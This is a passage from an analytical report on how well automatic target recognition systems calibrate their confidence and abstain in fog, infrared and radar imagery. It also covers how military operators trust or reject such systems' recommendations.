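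The cost-based method does not currently guarantee a maximum miss rate in any weather. Taylor and colleagues plan to apply conformal risk control to λ, so that the system would raise a user's λ whenever necessary to stay within a miss budget. They also plan to recalibrate the probabilities for fog and to compare the costs of the full method with those of simpler ones on both datasets.

The study's definition of a correct box would also need changing for ATR, because it would accept a tank labelled "truck". The definition requires only that a box cover an object of the right broad group, such as vehicles, since confusing a car with a truck rarely matters for avoiding a collision.

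### Rejecting the whole image

A detector can also reject an entire image and flag it for a person. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, built such systems from four standard detectors. They calculated each image's uncertainty by subtracting the scores of its three highest-scoring boxes from 1 and averaging the results. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2. Using only the highest-scoring boxes matters because a detector may draw up to 100 per image, most of them noise.

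Researchers set the rejection threshold without using any unfamiliar images. They blanked out the labelled objects in ordinary validation images and treated the results as images to reject. The uncertainty estimates distinguished images containing known objects from images containing none, with an AUROC of 94 to 98%. They also rose as artificial damage to the images became more severe and the detectors' accuracy fell.

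The AUROC measures how well the method spots images that contain no known object, so the high value does not show that the method can recognise bad fog. A clear picture of an empty road and a foggy picture of a hidden convoy may both produce only low-scoring boxes, and the system would reject both. In military surveillance, where most images probably contain no target, this rule could send analysts a large number of images of empty fields.

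Oksuz and colleagues scored the complete systems on rejecting the right images and on detection and calibration in both ordinary and corrupted images. The best overall scores were 43.5% for everyday objects and 44.7% for driving scenes, and Oksuz and colleagues advise extra care before using such detectors where safety is at stake. Detection was a bigger weakness than rejection. The best system for everyday objects scored 89% on rejection, but its detection error was 72% on ordinary images and 82% on corrupted ones.

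### Is abstention useless in bad weather?

One objection is that a system that abstains whenever conditions are bad gives no help when people most need it. The tank calculation supports this. At 250 m in fog, 12% of the names are wrong even when the system names only one vehicle in ten, so a strict error limit would leave almost every vehicle unnamed. A person looking at the same picture may not do much better.

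Oksuz and colleagues partly account for the objection in their scoring. A system loses points for rejecting an image with mild or moderate damage, so it can't score well by refusing everything difficult. At the highest severity, rejection carries no penalty, because the image may not contain enough evidence for anyone to detect the objects.

How much the objection matters depends on how bad each kind of error is. When a false identification is twenty times as bad as a miss, withholding a label that is 80% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.8 misses, and reporting it has an expected loss of 4. Withholding is better even if nobody reviews the case afterwards. In surveillance with λ = 4, where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, hiding the same box would have an expected loss of 3.2 false alarms and showing it only 0.2, so abstaining would be a serious mistake.

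A system can also withhold part of an answer. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues let an ImageNet classifier give a broader category when it was unsure, and used risk control to limit how far that category was from the true class. An ATR system could report "armoured vehicle" when fog hides the parts that distinguish a tank from a self-propelled gun.

A system that withholds a recommendation can start a search for better evidence by directing a radar at the vehicle, sending a drone closer or asking an analyst to look. Suppose a second look always settles the question and costs as much as 0.3 misses, while a false identification costs as much as 20. If p is the probability that the label is correct, the system minimizes expected cost by reporting the label when p is at least 0.985, dropping it when p is below 0.3, and referring everything in between. For a vehicle that is 80% likely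 to be a tank, the expected cost is 0.3 for referral, 0.8 for dropping the label and 4 for reporting it. The cost of referral rises if the vehicle is likely to leave before anyone can check, and above about 0.95 misses, referral is never the best choice.

Withholding a recommendation depends on another sensor or person being available to take the case. Fog affects a whole area at once, so referrals arrive together. Suppose a system observes 200 vehicles an hour and refers 5% of them to analysts in clear weather and 50% in fog. Referrals rise from 10 an hour to 100. If the analysts can check only 30 an hour, the system has to decide the other 170 cases itself, including 70 that it would otherwise have referred.

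## How well have these methods worked on infrared and radar targets?

A system that abstains needs a confidence threshold, and developers can set one reliably only with labelled images like those the system will process in use. Such images of military vehicles are scarce, partly because armed forces keep them confidential. Most public tests on military imagery measure whether a system can flag an unknown vehicle. There is much less evidence on how confident a system remains when fog, snow or smoke obscures a known one.

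### The US Army's infrared vehicle dataset

Much of the public research on infrared ATR uses videos that the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate recorded for developers. The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) distributes the collection, which researchers call DSIAC or, in earlier work, SENSIAC. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest public thermal dataset for ground-based military platforms.

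The vehicles include the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the 2S3 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun, and a civilian pickup and SUV. Each vehicle drove around a 100 m circle at 10 miles an hour, so the camera filmed it from 72 angles. The Army repeated this at nine distances from 1 to 5 km, by day and by night, and recorded one minute of video each time. That makes 18 videos and 32,400 frames per vehicle.

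The infrared camera works in the mid-wave band (3 to 5 micrometres). Its pixels are 28 micrometres apart behind a 300 mm lens, so each one covers about 9 cm of the scene at 1 km and 47 cm at 5 km. A 7 m vehicle seen from the side is therefore about 75 pixels long at 1 km, 30 at 2.5 km, 25 at 3 km and 15 at 5 km.

Researchers can use these recordings to test a model at different distances and viewing angles, and by day and night, but not in fog, snow or smoke, because the Army filmed in a desert and did not vary the weather in this way. Adding artificial fog would only partly solve this, because the fog equation used for ordinary photographs describes scattered daylight, whereas fog and smoke in front of an infrared camera also absorb some of the target's heat radiation and emit their own. Snow changes the temperature of both the vehicle's surface and the ground behind it.

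The frames also vary less than one would expect from their number. At 10 miles an hour, a vehicle moves only about 15 cm from one frame to the next. If researchers divide the frames of one video at random into training and test sets, the test set will contain near copies of the training images.

Safdar and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. They trained detectors on four vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 km, then tested them on other frames from the same distances and on frames from 3 km. Their detector, YOLOatr, had a mean average precision of 99.6% at the training distances but 37.7% at 3 km. The standard detector they started from, YOLOv5s, fell from 99.4% to 26.3%.

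They attribute the drop to smaller targets, loss of structure and different background clutter. But a vehicle looks only a sixth smaller at 3 km than at 2.5 km, so size alone probably doesn't explain it. The detectors had probably learned features of the particular videos in addition to those of the vehicles. At 3 km, YOLOatr's average precision was 62% for the T-72 and 16% for the pickup, and only about half of all its boxes were correct.

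The YOLOatr study tested changed views of known vehicles, but it measured accuracy, not calibration, so we don't know whether the model's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy. Lower scores would at least have warned an operator.

### Can a system flag an unknown vehicle in infrared?

In *Detecting unseen targets during inference in infrared imaging*, D'Acremont, Baussard and colleagues (2019) address the problem that convolutional networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. An infrared target's appearance varies with its surroundings, the viewpoint and the target's own state, and training a network to handle one kind of disturbance doesn't prepare it for others. They therefore left a trained network unchanged and added a check on its inputs.

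They tried two checks, a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor. The first learns a boundary around the training examples and flags anything outside it. The second compares the density of training examples around a new image with the density around that image's neighbours. If the neighbours typically lie 1 unit from one another but the new image lies 4 units from them, the factor is about 4, whereas a familiar image would have a factor near 1. Because the comparison is local, the method can tolerate larger distances for a class whose images vary more.

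D'Acremont and colleagues tested both checks on SENSIAC with targets the network had not seen in training and with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network. Neither kind of input represents a known vehicle in bad weather.

A later method, SCOUR, also adds a check to an existing classifier. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, trained a second network on the same images of known vehicles. It outputs a number sₖ for each class k, and training pushes this number toward 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The system then calculates

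s′ₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ and r = maxₖ (pₖ · s′ₖ)

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the second network's output for known vehicles of class k, and pₖ is the classifier's probability. If r is below a threshold, the system labels the target "unknown".

Suppose the second network's output for real tanks averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier labels two new images "tank" with confidence 0.9, and the second network gives them 0.95 and 0.70. Their s′ values are +1 and −4, so the products for "tank" are 0.9 and −3.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept only the first image as a tank, although the classifier was equally confident about both. These products can be negative or greater than 1, so r ranks images by familiarity but is not a calibrated probability.

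Cuellar and colleagues divided the DSIAC vehicles into known and unknown ones in three ways. The table compares SCOUR with the best result from three earlier methods.

| Known vehicles | Unknown vehicles | AUROC, SCOUR | AUROC, best earlier method | Known vehicles named correctly, SCOUR | Same, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, SUV | 0.90 | 0.80 | 83% | 82% |
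| Tracked | Wheeled | 0.79 | 0.67 | 79% | 78% |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 0.87 | 0.80 | 70% | 80% |

SCOUR separated known from unknown vehicles best in all three tests, but when the known vehicles were the wheeled ones, it classified fewer of them correctly than two of the three earlier methods did. In the first test, a larger network raised accuracy slightly, to 84%, but lowered the AUROC to 0.82, so a more accurate classifier isn't always better at rejecting unknown vehicles.

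The plain softmax score of a carefully trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 in the first and third tests, which fits Jaeger and colleagues' finding that softmax confidence is hard to beat. But when the unknown vehicles were the wheeled ones, its AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A developer who had run only the first test would not have seen this failure.

The AUROC also counts a known vehicle as a success if its score is high, even if the system gives it the wrong name. In the first test, the system misnamed about one known vehicle in six. An operator could see a BMP-2 labelled "2S3" with no flag, and the error would not lower the AUROC.

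All three tests concern unknown vehicles. A T-72 in fog might also produce a low output from the second network, and the system would then call it unknown. That would be a useful warning if the classifier had misidentified the tank, but otherwise a false alarm, and the published results don't show which would be more common.

### Infrared confidence when the target blends in

The most detailed public evidence on infrared calibration under poor conditions is from a study of detecting drones rather than ground vehicles. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used 318 pairs of videos showing the same drones in visible light and thermal infrared. They trained a detector for each camera, gave both an evidential output, which reports how much evidence supports an answer,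 and then combined the two. The only class is "drone", so the study tests degraded views of a known target but no unknown targets.

The dataset grades videos by thermal crossover, in which the target's temperature matches that of its background. The overlap score in the table has a maximum of 1 and combines how well the boxes fit with a penalty for missed drones.

| Thermal crossover | ECE, infrared | ECE, visible | ECE, combined | Overlap score, infrared | Overlap score, combined |
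|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hard | 0.218 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The infrared detector's calibration error was almost four times as large in the hard thermal crossover videos as in the easy ones. Thermal crossover can't be the whole cause, because the visible detector's error also more than quadrupled, and a visible camera doesn't record heat. Each video can have several difficulties at once, so the hard crossover videos may also be hard in other ways, such as fast motion or a very small drone. Suttorp and colleagues say that isolating such effects would require degrading the images in a controlled way.

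In low light, the infrared detector found drones better than the visible one, and its ECE was low, at 0.045. But its uncertainty was misleading about box position, tending to be lower where the boxes fitted worse. The rank correlation between uncertainty and overlap was +0.28, when a useful measure should give a negative number. The visible detector's correlation was −0.40, so its uncertainty would have given an operator at night better warning of badly placed boxes.

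The detectors also estimated the uncertainty of each box's position directly. In visible light, a badly placed box had a higher estimate than a well-placed one about 75% of the time. In infrared the figure was 56%, close to chance. The difference was about the same for small, medium and large drones, so the infrared camera's lower resolution probably doesn't explain it. Suttorp and colleagues suspect that infrared images have too little texture for the network to learn from. An uncertainty estimate that works well on visible-light images may therefore fail on infrared ones, even with the same network and training.

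### Why two cameras hardly ever disagreed

Suttorp and colleagues expected their combination rule to help when the cameras contradicted each other. It was designed to turn conflict into uncertainty, so that the system could withhold an answer. In the tests, measured conflict was practically zero in every frame, and the rule gave the same results as one that ignored conflict.

One reason lies in how the system treats a camera that finds nothing. It records complete ignorance, with an uncertainty of 1, instead of evidence that no drone is there. When there is no conflict, the combined uncertainty and the combined belief in a drone are

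u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂) and b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

Suppose the infrared detector reports a drone with a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, while the visible detector finds nothing. The combined belief is 0.98 and the combined uncertainty is 0.02, so the visible detector's failure to detect the drone has almost no effect on the combined result.

This choice keeps a camera that can't see in the dark from overriding one that can, which is sensible when missing a drone is worse than a false alarm. The combined system detected a drone in 95% of the frames that had one, against 89% for infrared alone and 85% for the visible camera alone. But it also reported a drone in 31% of the frames that had none, against 11% for infrared and 6% for the visible camera.

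The system was also supposed to abstain when the combined uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The highest uncertainty among the frames it was ready to report was 0.046, below the lowest threshold the researchers tried, so it never abstained. The most common disagreement, in which one camera found nothing, occurred in 16 to 22% of frames. Suttorp and colleagues propose counting a weak detection as partial evidence against a drone, but still treating a complete miss as ignorance.

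The low overall ECE of 0.057 for the combined system needs the same caution. In the test videos, frames with a drone outnumber those without by about 73 to 1. A program that output "drone, 0.99" for every frame would be right 98.6% of the time and have an ECE of about 0.004. Suttorp and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset like this makes a confident model look well calibrated. Most military surveillance imagery probably has the opposite imbalance, with long stretches of empty ground.

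### Radar sees through fog but has its own shifts

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves from an aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it collects along its path into an image. It supplies its own illumination, so it works equally well in the dark. Its waves are centimetres long, about a thousand times the width of a fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unaffected. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAR as able to observe objects in nearly all weather and light. Very heavy rain can still weaken some radar signals, and wet or snowy ground reflects them differently from dry ground.

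A radar image shows a vehicle as a pattern of bright spots, many of them from flat plates and corners that reflect the waves straight back. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, some spots vanish and others appear. Rotating a turret or opening a hatch can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues list changes of pose and moving parts among the variations an ATR system must withstand, along with speckle (a grainy pattern produced by overlapping echoes), partial concealment and jamming. They also want systems to generalize to other radar frequencies and resolutions. A radar model can therefore be confidently wrong even in perfect weather, as an infrared model can be after a tank's engine has cooled.

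Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, note that deep classifiers generally lack confidence estimates that match their performance. They calibrated such classifiers using only a small amount of measured radar data, both when every target belonged to a known class and when some did not. They then used the calibrated scores to build prediction sets, which are lists of possible targets that should leave out the true one no more often than the user chooses to allow.

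The small amount of data is realistic for ATR, but it limits the error rates that can be guaranteed for such a list. With the conformal procedure described earlier, a 10% error limit requires at least nine calibration images, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. With fewer images, the list must name every class to meet the limit. Calibration on vehicles seen from one side also doesn't guarantee the error rate for the same vehicles seen from the front, and a list of known types cannot include a target of an unknown type.

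*Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) treats misclassified known targets and undetected unknown targets as a single problem. During training, the method generates artificial new classes with soft labels, which divide the probability among several classes. This exposes the network to the uncertain regions around the classes it knows. In use, the system scores how identifiable a target is by measuring how similar and dissimilar the input is to what it has learned. It outperformed other methods at both recognition and assessing reliability on two widely used datasets. Like SCOUR, it addresses new samples from known and unknown classes, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a known target seen under much worse conditions.

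The field still gives calibration little weight when judging its systems. Zhou and colleagues list accuracy, generalisation, robustness and efficiency as the qualities to evaluate in radar ATR. A system could do well on all four and still attach a confidence score of 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also call for larger datasets and fairer benchmarks, and note that a 2016 review of complete ATR systems relied mainly on conditions like those of MSTAR, an older set of vehicle images, rather than on cluttered cities or scenes with several targets.

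### How accurate has Maven been?

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme's recognition models, which find and label objects, from the Smart System, which displays their output with many other kinds of data. Reports that the Smart System lets a small team select targets much faster are therefore not evidence that the models are accurate.

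The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article that relays them, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, and fell to 30% in snow. Air Force Times, which traces the numbers to Pentagon data, puts the low figure below 30% and applies it to bad weather or poor visibility in general. Neither account reports how well people identified tanks in snow. They may also have done much worse than 84%, so the size of Maven's disadvantage there is unknown.

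Terrain seems to matter as much as weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, mentions models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models had probably learned to rely on the background. The public DSIAC videos also show desert, so they test infrared models in the kind of terrain where Maven reportedly did best.

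According to the same review, the algorithms also struggled in Ukraine with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which develops the recognition models, had not usually trained them on destroyed equipment and was using the war to improve them. A wreck doesn't clearly belong to either a known or an unknown class. Labeling a burnt-out T-72 "tank" with 0.95 confidence may be correct and count toward good calibration, yet still lead to a missile strike on a tank that is already destroyed.

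Camouflage causes misses, which calibration figures leave out. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

Maven has probably improved since these tests. Citing Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the earliest detections, in Somalia, were wrong more than half the time and that the technology then got better. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists raising the models' accuracy to human level or above among the objectives the agency has helped commanders with, but gives no test results for this. Air Force Times still relied on the 2024 figures in its 2026 coverage of the war with Iran.

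### From accuracy to confidence

None of the public Maven figures measures calibration, so they don't show whether the system's confidence scores fell with its accuracy in snow. If the average score was 0.60 overall and 0.30 in snow, the scores matched accuracy on average, and a sensible threshold would have hidden many of the mistakes. If the average stayed at 0.60 in snow, the scores there were too high by 0.30.

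A fairly small experiment would be enough to find out. Suppose the Army collected 100 separate sightings in snow that the system scored at 0.95, then checked what each vehicle was. If the score were calibrated, about 95 labels would be right, and chance would rarely bring the number below 90. A result of 80 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The sightings would have to be of different vehicles at different times, because 100 frames from one video of one tank would amount to little more than a single sighting. The test would also have to record vehicles the system missed.

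Even a well-calibrated score covers only what the model has learned to recognise, so a score for "vehicle" contains no information about who is inside. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severely injured a third, who later told NPR that they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

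One military test has public figures for both accuracy and confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described the test of an experimental target recognition program in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. When it searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

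That gap of 65 percentage points is larger than the 56 points that Fauzan and Surya measured for Qwen3-VL-2B in their thickest fog. The Air Force figures are rough, and Simpson did not say how many images they were based on. The gap was also caused by simultaneous changes in sensor, viewing angle and number of targets, rather than by weather. Still, the test shows that a military recognition program can lose most of its accuracy while its confidence stays high.

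Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator whom Defense One quotes, similarly says that a program becomes brittle when its training images come mostly from one viewpoint and too few come from other angles, distances or conditions. Developers of self-driving cars can film more streets, but ATR developers can't easily film a rival's missile launchers from every side, especially in snow, so they increasingly train on artificial images. Those may improve accuracy, but checking the confidence scores still requires real images of the targets.

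## What do operators do when a target recommendation is confident and wrong?

When a person reviews an ATR system's output, a false label leads to an attack only if that person accepts it. The reviewer may show automation bias, accepting a machine's answer when other evidence should have led them to reject it, or algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's answer more readily than the same answer from a person. Researchers have tested soldiers and civilians for both. Fog or darkness can cause the machine to make a mistake, leave its confidence score high and hide the evidence that would expose the mistake, but few experiments combine all three conditions.

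### Ten errors or seventy

Suppose an aid displays a confidence of 0.95 in all weather, but is right 95% of the time in clear air and 65% of the time in fog. An operator who accepts 200 recommendations in each would accept 10 errors in clear air and 70 in fog.

If one day in ten is foggy, the aid makes 160 errors in 2,000 recommendations over ten days. It is right 92% of the time, close enough to the displayed 95% that a routine review might not cause concern. But 70 of the 160 errors fall on the foggy day. A commander who assumed independent errors at a rate of 5% would plan for about 10 a day and expect more than 17 only rarely.

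Because the same fog affects every target, false labels can also seem to confirm one another. Suppose the aid labels five vehicles in a row "tank" in fog that makes 35% of such labels wrong. If the errors were independent, all five would be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. But if the vehicles are a truck convoy and the fog makes every truck on that road look like a tank, all five labels are wrong. An operator will still find five matching labels more convincing than one. Asking a second analyst to look at the same picture also gives less protection than it seems to, because both analysts see the targets through the same fog.

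Generating targets faster makes this worse. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) contrasts a human-led process that might identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If fog cut the AI system's accuracy to 65%, about 35 of its first 100 targets would be wrong, and analysts would have two days to find them instead of a year.

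### When the operator cannot see well either

An operator who doubts a label in clear air can check the picture, but in fog that is the same poor picture that misled the model. In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) measured how soldiers use an imperfect aid when their own view gets worse.

Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets that popped up 75 to 200 m away for three or four seconds each. In every run, ten targets had enemy camouflage and five had friendly camouflage. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest goggles made the light close to that at dusk.

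A switch on the rifle simulated an aid that sends a signal to the target and waits for a coded reply. The soldier heard either "friend" or "unknown". The perfect version of the aid identified all five friends, while the "60% reliable" version identified three and gave "unknown" for the other two. Both versions gave "unknown" for every enemy. Kogler told the soldiers before each run which version they had.

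Each row of the table covers 60 friendly targets per type of aid. The last column shows the average of the soldiers' own estimates of how much they relied on their eyes rather than the aid.

| Light reaching the eye | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Friends shot, perfect aid | Reliance on eyesight, 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 | 42% |
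| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 | 23% |

Light level and the type of aid interacted (p = 0.024). Darkness did the most harm when soldiers had no aid and none when they had a perfect one. The imperfect aid was still worth having, because it roughly halved the number of friends shot at every light level and had no significant effect on how many enemies the soldiers missed or how fast they fired.

However, the soldiers probably caught fewer of the aid's mistakes when wearing darker goggles. In each row, the 60% aid failed to recognise 24 of the 60 friends. No soldier shot more than two of the five friends in any run with this aid, and none shot a friend when using the perfect aid, so the friends they shot were probably the ones the 60% aid had called "unknown". If so, the soldiers held their fire on 15 of the 24 unrecognised friends through the clearest goggles, 12 through the middle ones and 7 through the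 darkest.

In the example with 200 recommendations, if operators caught errors as often as the soldiers did through the clearest goggles, they would accept about 4 of the 10 errors on a clear day. If they caught errors only as often as the soldiers did through the darkest goggles, they would accept about 50 of the 70 errors on a foggy day. Fog would then multiply the aid's errors by seven and the accepted errors by about 13. The comparison is rough, because some soldiers may have avoided shooting a friend only because they ran out of time.

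Kogler treats the friendly fire in the dark as misuse of the aid, meaning that soldiers relied on it too much. The counts only weakly support this. Through the darkest goggles, soldiers shot 71% of the friends that the aid had failed to recognise, but they also shot 68% of friends when they had no aid. Through the clearest goggles, the figures were 38% and 33%. The wrong answers may mostly have failed to prevent shootings rather than causing them. With only 24 unrecognised friends at each goggle level, either explanation is possible.

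The soldiers' own estimates show more clearly that they relied on the aid more as their view got worse. Kogler links this to an earlier finding by Lee and Moray that people used automation only when they trusted it more than their own manual control. In this experiment, relying more on the aid in the dark made sense because the goggles did not affect it. But fog affects both the operator and a camera-based ATR system. If the operator's confidence falls while the displayed score stays at 0.95, the operator has more reason to defer to the aid just as it becomes less reliable.

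The experiment also shows how a single reliability figure can mislead. The "60%" was how often the aid recognised a friend. A soldier who heard "unknown" needed to know the share of "unknown" targets that were enemies, which was 10 out of 12, or 83%. That share depends on how many enemies and friends are on the battlefield. With 10 enemies and 100 friends, the same aid would answer "unknown" for all 10 enemies and about 40 friends, so only 20% of its "unknown" targets would be enemies.

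### Does it help to know how reliable an aid is?

Knowing how reliable a recommendation is helps only if people act on that knowledge, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Kogler describes a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) in which students searched pictures of military terrain for camouflaged soldiers, helped by an automated detector that was 60%, 75% or 100% reliable. Relying on the detector too much (misuse) was more common than relying on it too little (disuse), even when its reliability was very low. The students did not seem especially sensitive to its reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that automation bias, too much trust or a lack of motivation might explain this, and called for tests under more realistic stress.

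Kogler's soldiers, who were under that stress, also adjusted less than one might expect. Averaged over the three goggles, they reported 42% reliance on their eyesight with the 60% aid and 31% with the perfect one. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated combat identification task with an aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. The informed group adjusted its decisions to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the other group did. This is good evidence for telling operators how reliable an aid is, but a figure they learn in advance is usually an average over many conditions, and fog can arrive in the middle of a shift. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) tested displays that show an aid's reliability while the operator is using it. An ATR system in changeable weather needs that kind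 of display, provided it can measure its own reliability correctly.

Long experience with a good system may make people less prepared for its failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for ATR, an operator who has used a system through months of clear weather may be badly prepared for its errors in fog. Practice that includes foggy images, with feedback on which labels were wrong, might help more than a written warning.

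### Do soldiers trust AI too much or too little?

Recent experiments with military personnel suggest that people do not simply approve whatever the software recommends. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest of these studies. It used a rebuilt interface of a real decision-support system, software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

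Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

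This is strong evidence of algorithm aversion, since it compares software directly with people. It is much weaker evidence that operators would reject enough wrong recommendations in bad weather, because an operator can trust software less than a person and still trust it more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose soldiers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends. They are averse to the software, but if fog has left only 40% of its recommendations right, they still approve far too many.

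People may also behave differently in an experiment than in a war. One of Schneier's readers contrasted the result with reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. According to those reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders would accept. If so, calibration mattered a great deal, because a commander who accepts a score of 0.90 may be accepting an error rate much higher than 10%.

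### Cadets and a label that meant nothing

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

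In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages also count the trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for background and skill.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task: they got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

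Both groups appeared to reject correct advice (in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public) far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 or so easier rounds expected with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

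As a simple form of confidence information, participants also read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the first description and 4.6% with the second. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

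The advice in this experiment was equally likely to be right under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no connection to accuracy, although in ordinary life it is sensible to trust a tested system more. Operators face the same problem when an ATR system displays 0.95 in fog. Training people to pay attention to confidence information makes them more effective when that information is correct, but it also makes them easier to mislead when it is wrong.

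The younger comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), which used the same task with a representative sample of 9,000 adults. In the full sample, people did switch more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Over-reliance was also more common among people who knew a little about AI than among those who knew a lot. A short introduction to an ATR system might therefore raise an operator's trust before it improves their judgement.

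Operators can also cause deaths by trusting a system too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. In realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may not always take an AI system's data into account, in which case even a perfectly calibrated warning would not help.

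### The missing experiment

A direct test of operators in fog would vary the image, the aid's accuracy and how closely its displayed confidence matches that accuracy. The main experiments varied only some of these.

| Study | The person's view | The aid's accuracy | Confidence information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogler | Three levels of darkness | Recognised 60% or 100% of friends | Soldiers knew the true reliability |
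| Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft features partly or fully hidden | Right or wrong at random | "Tested" or "still being tested", unrelated to accuracy |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No reported change | No reported change | More or less explanation |

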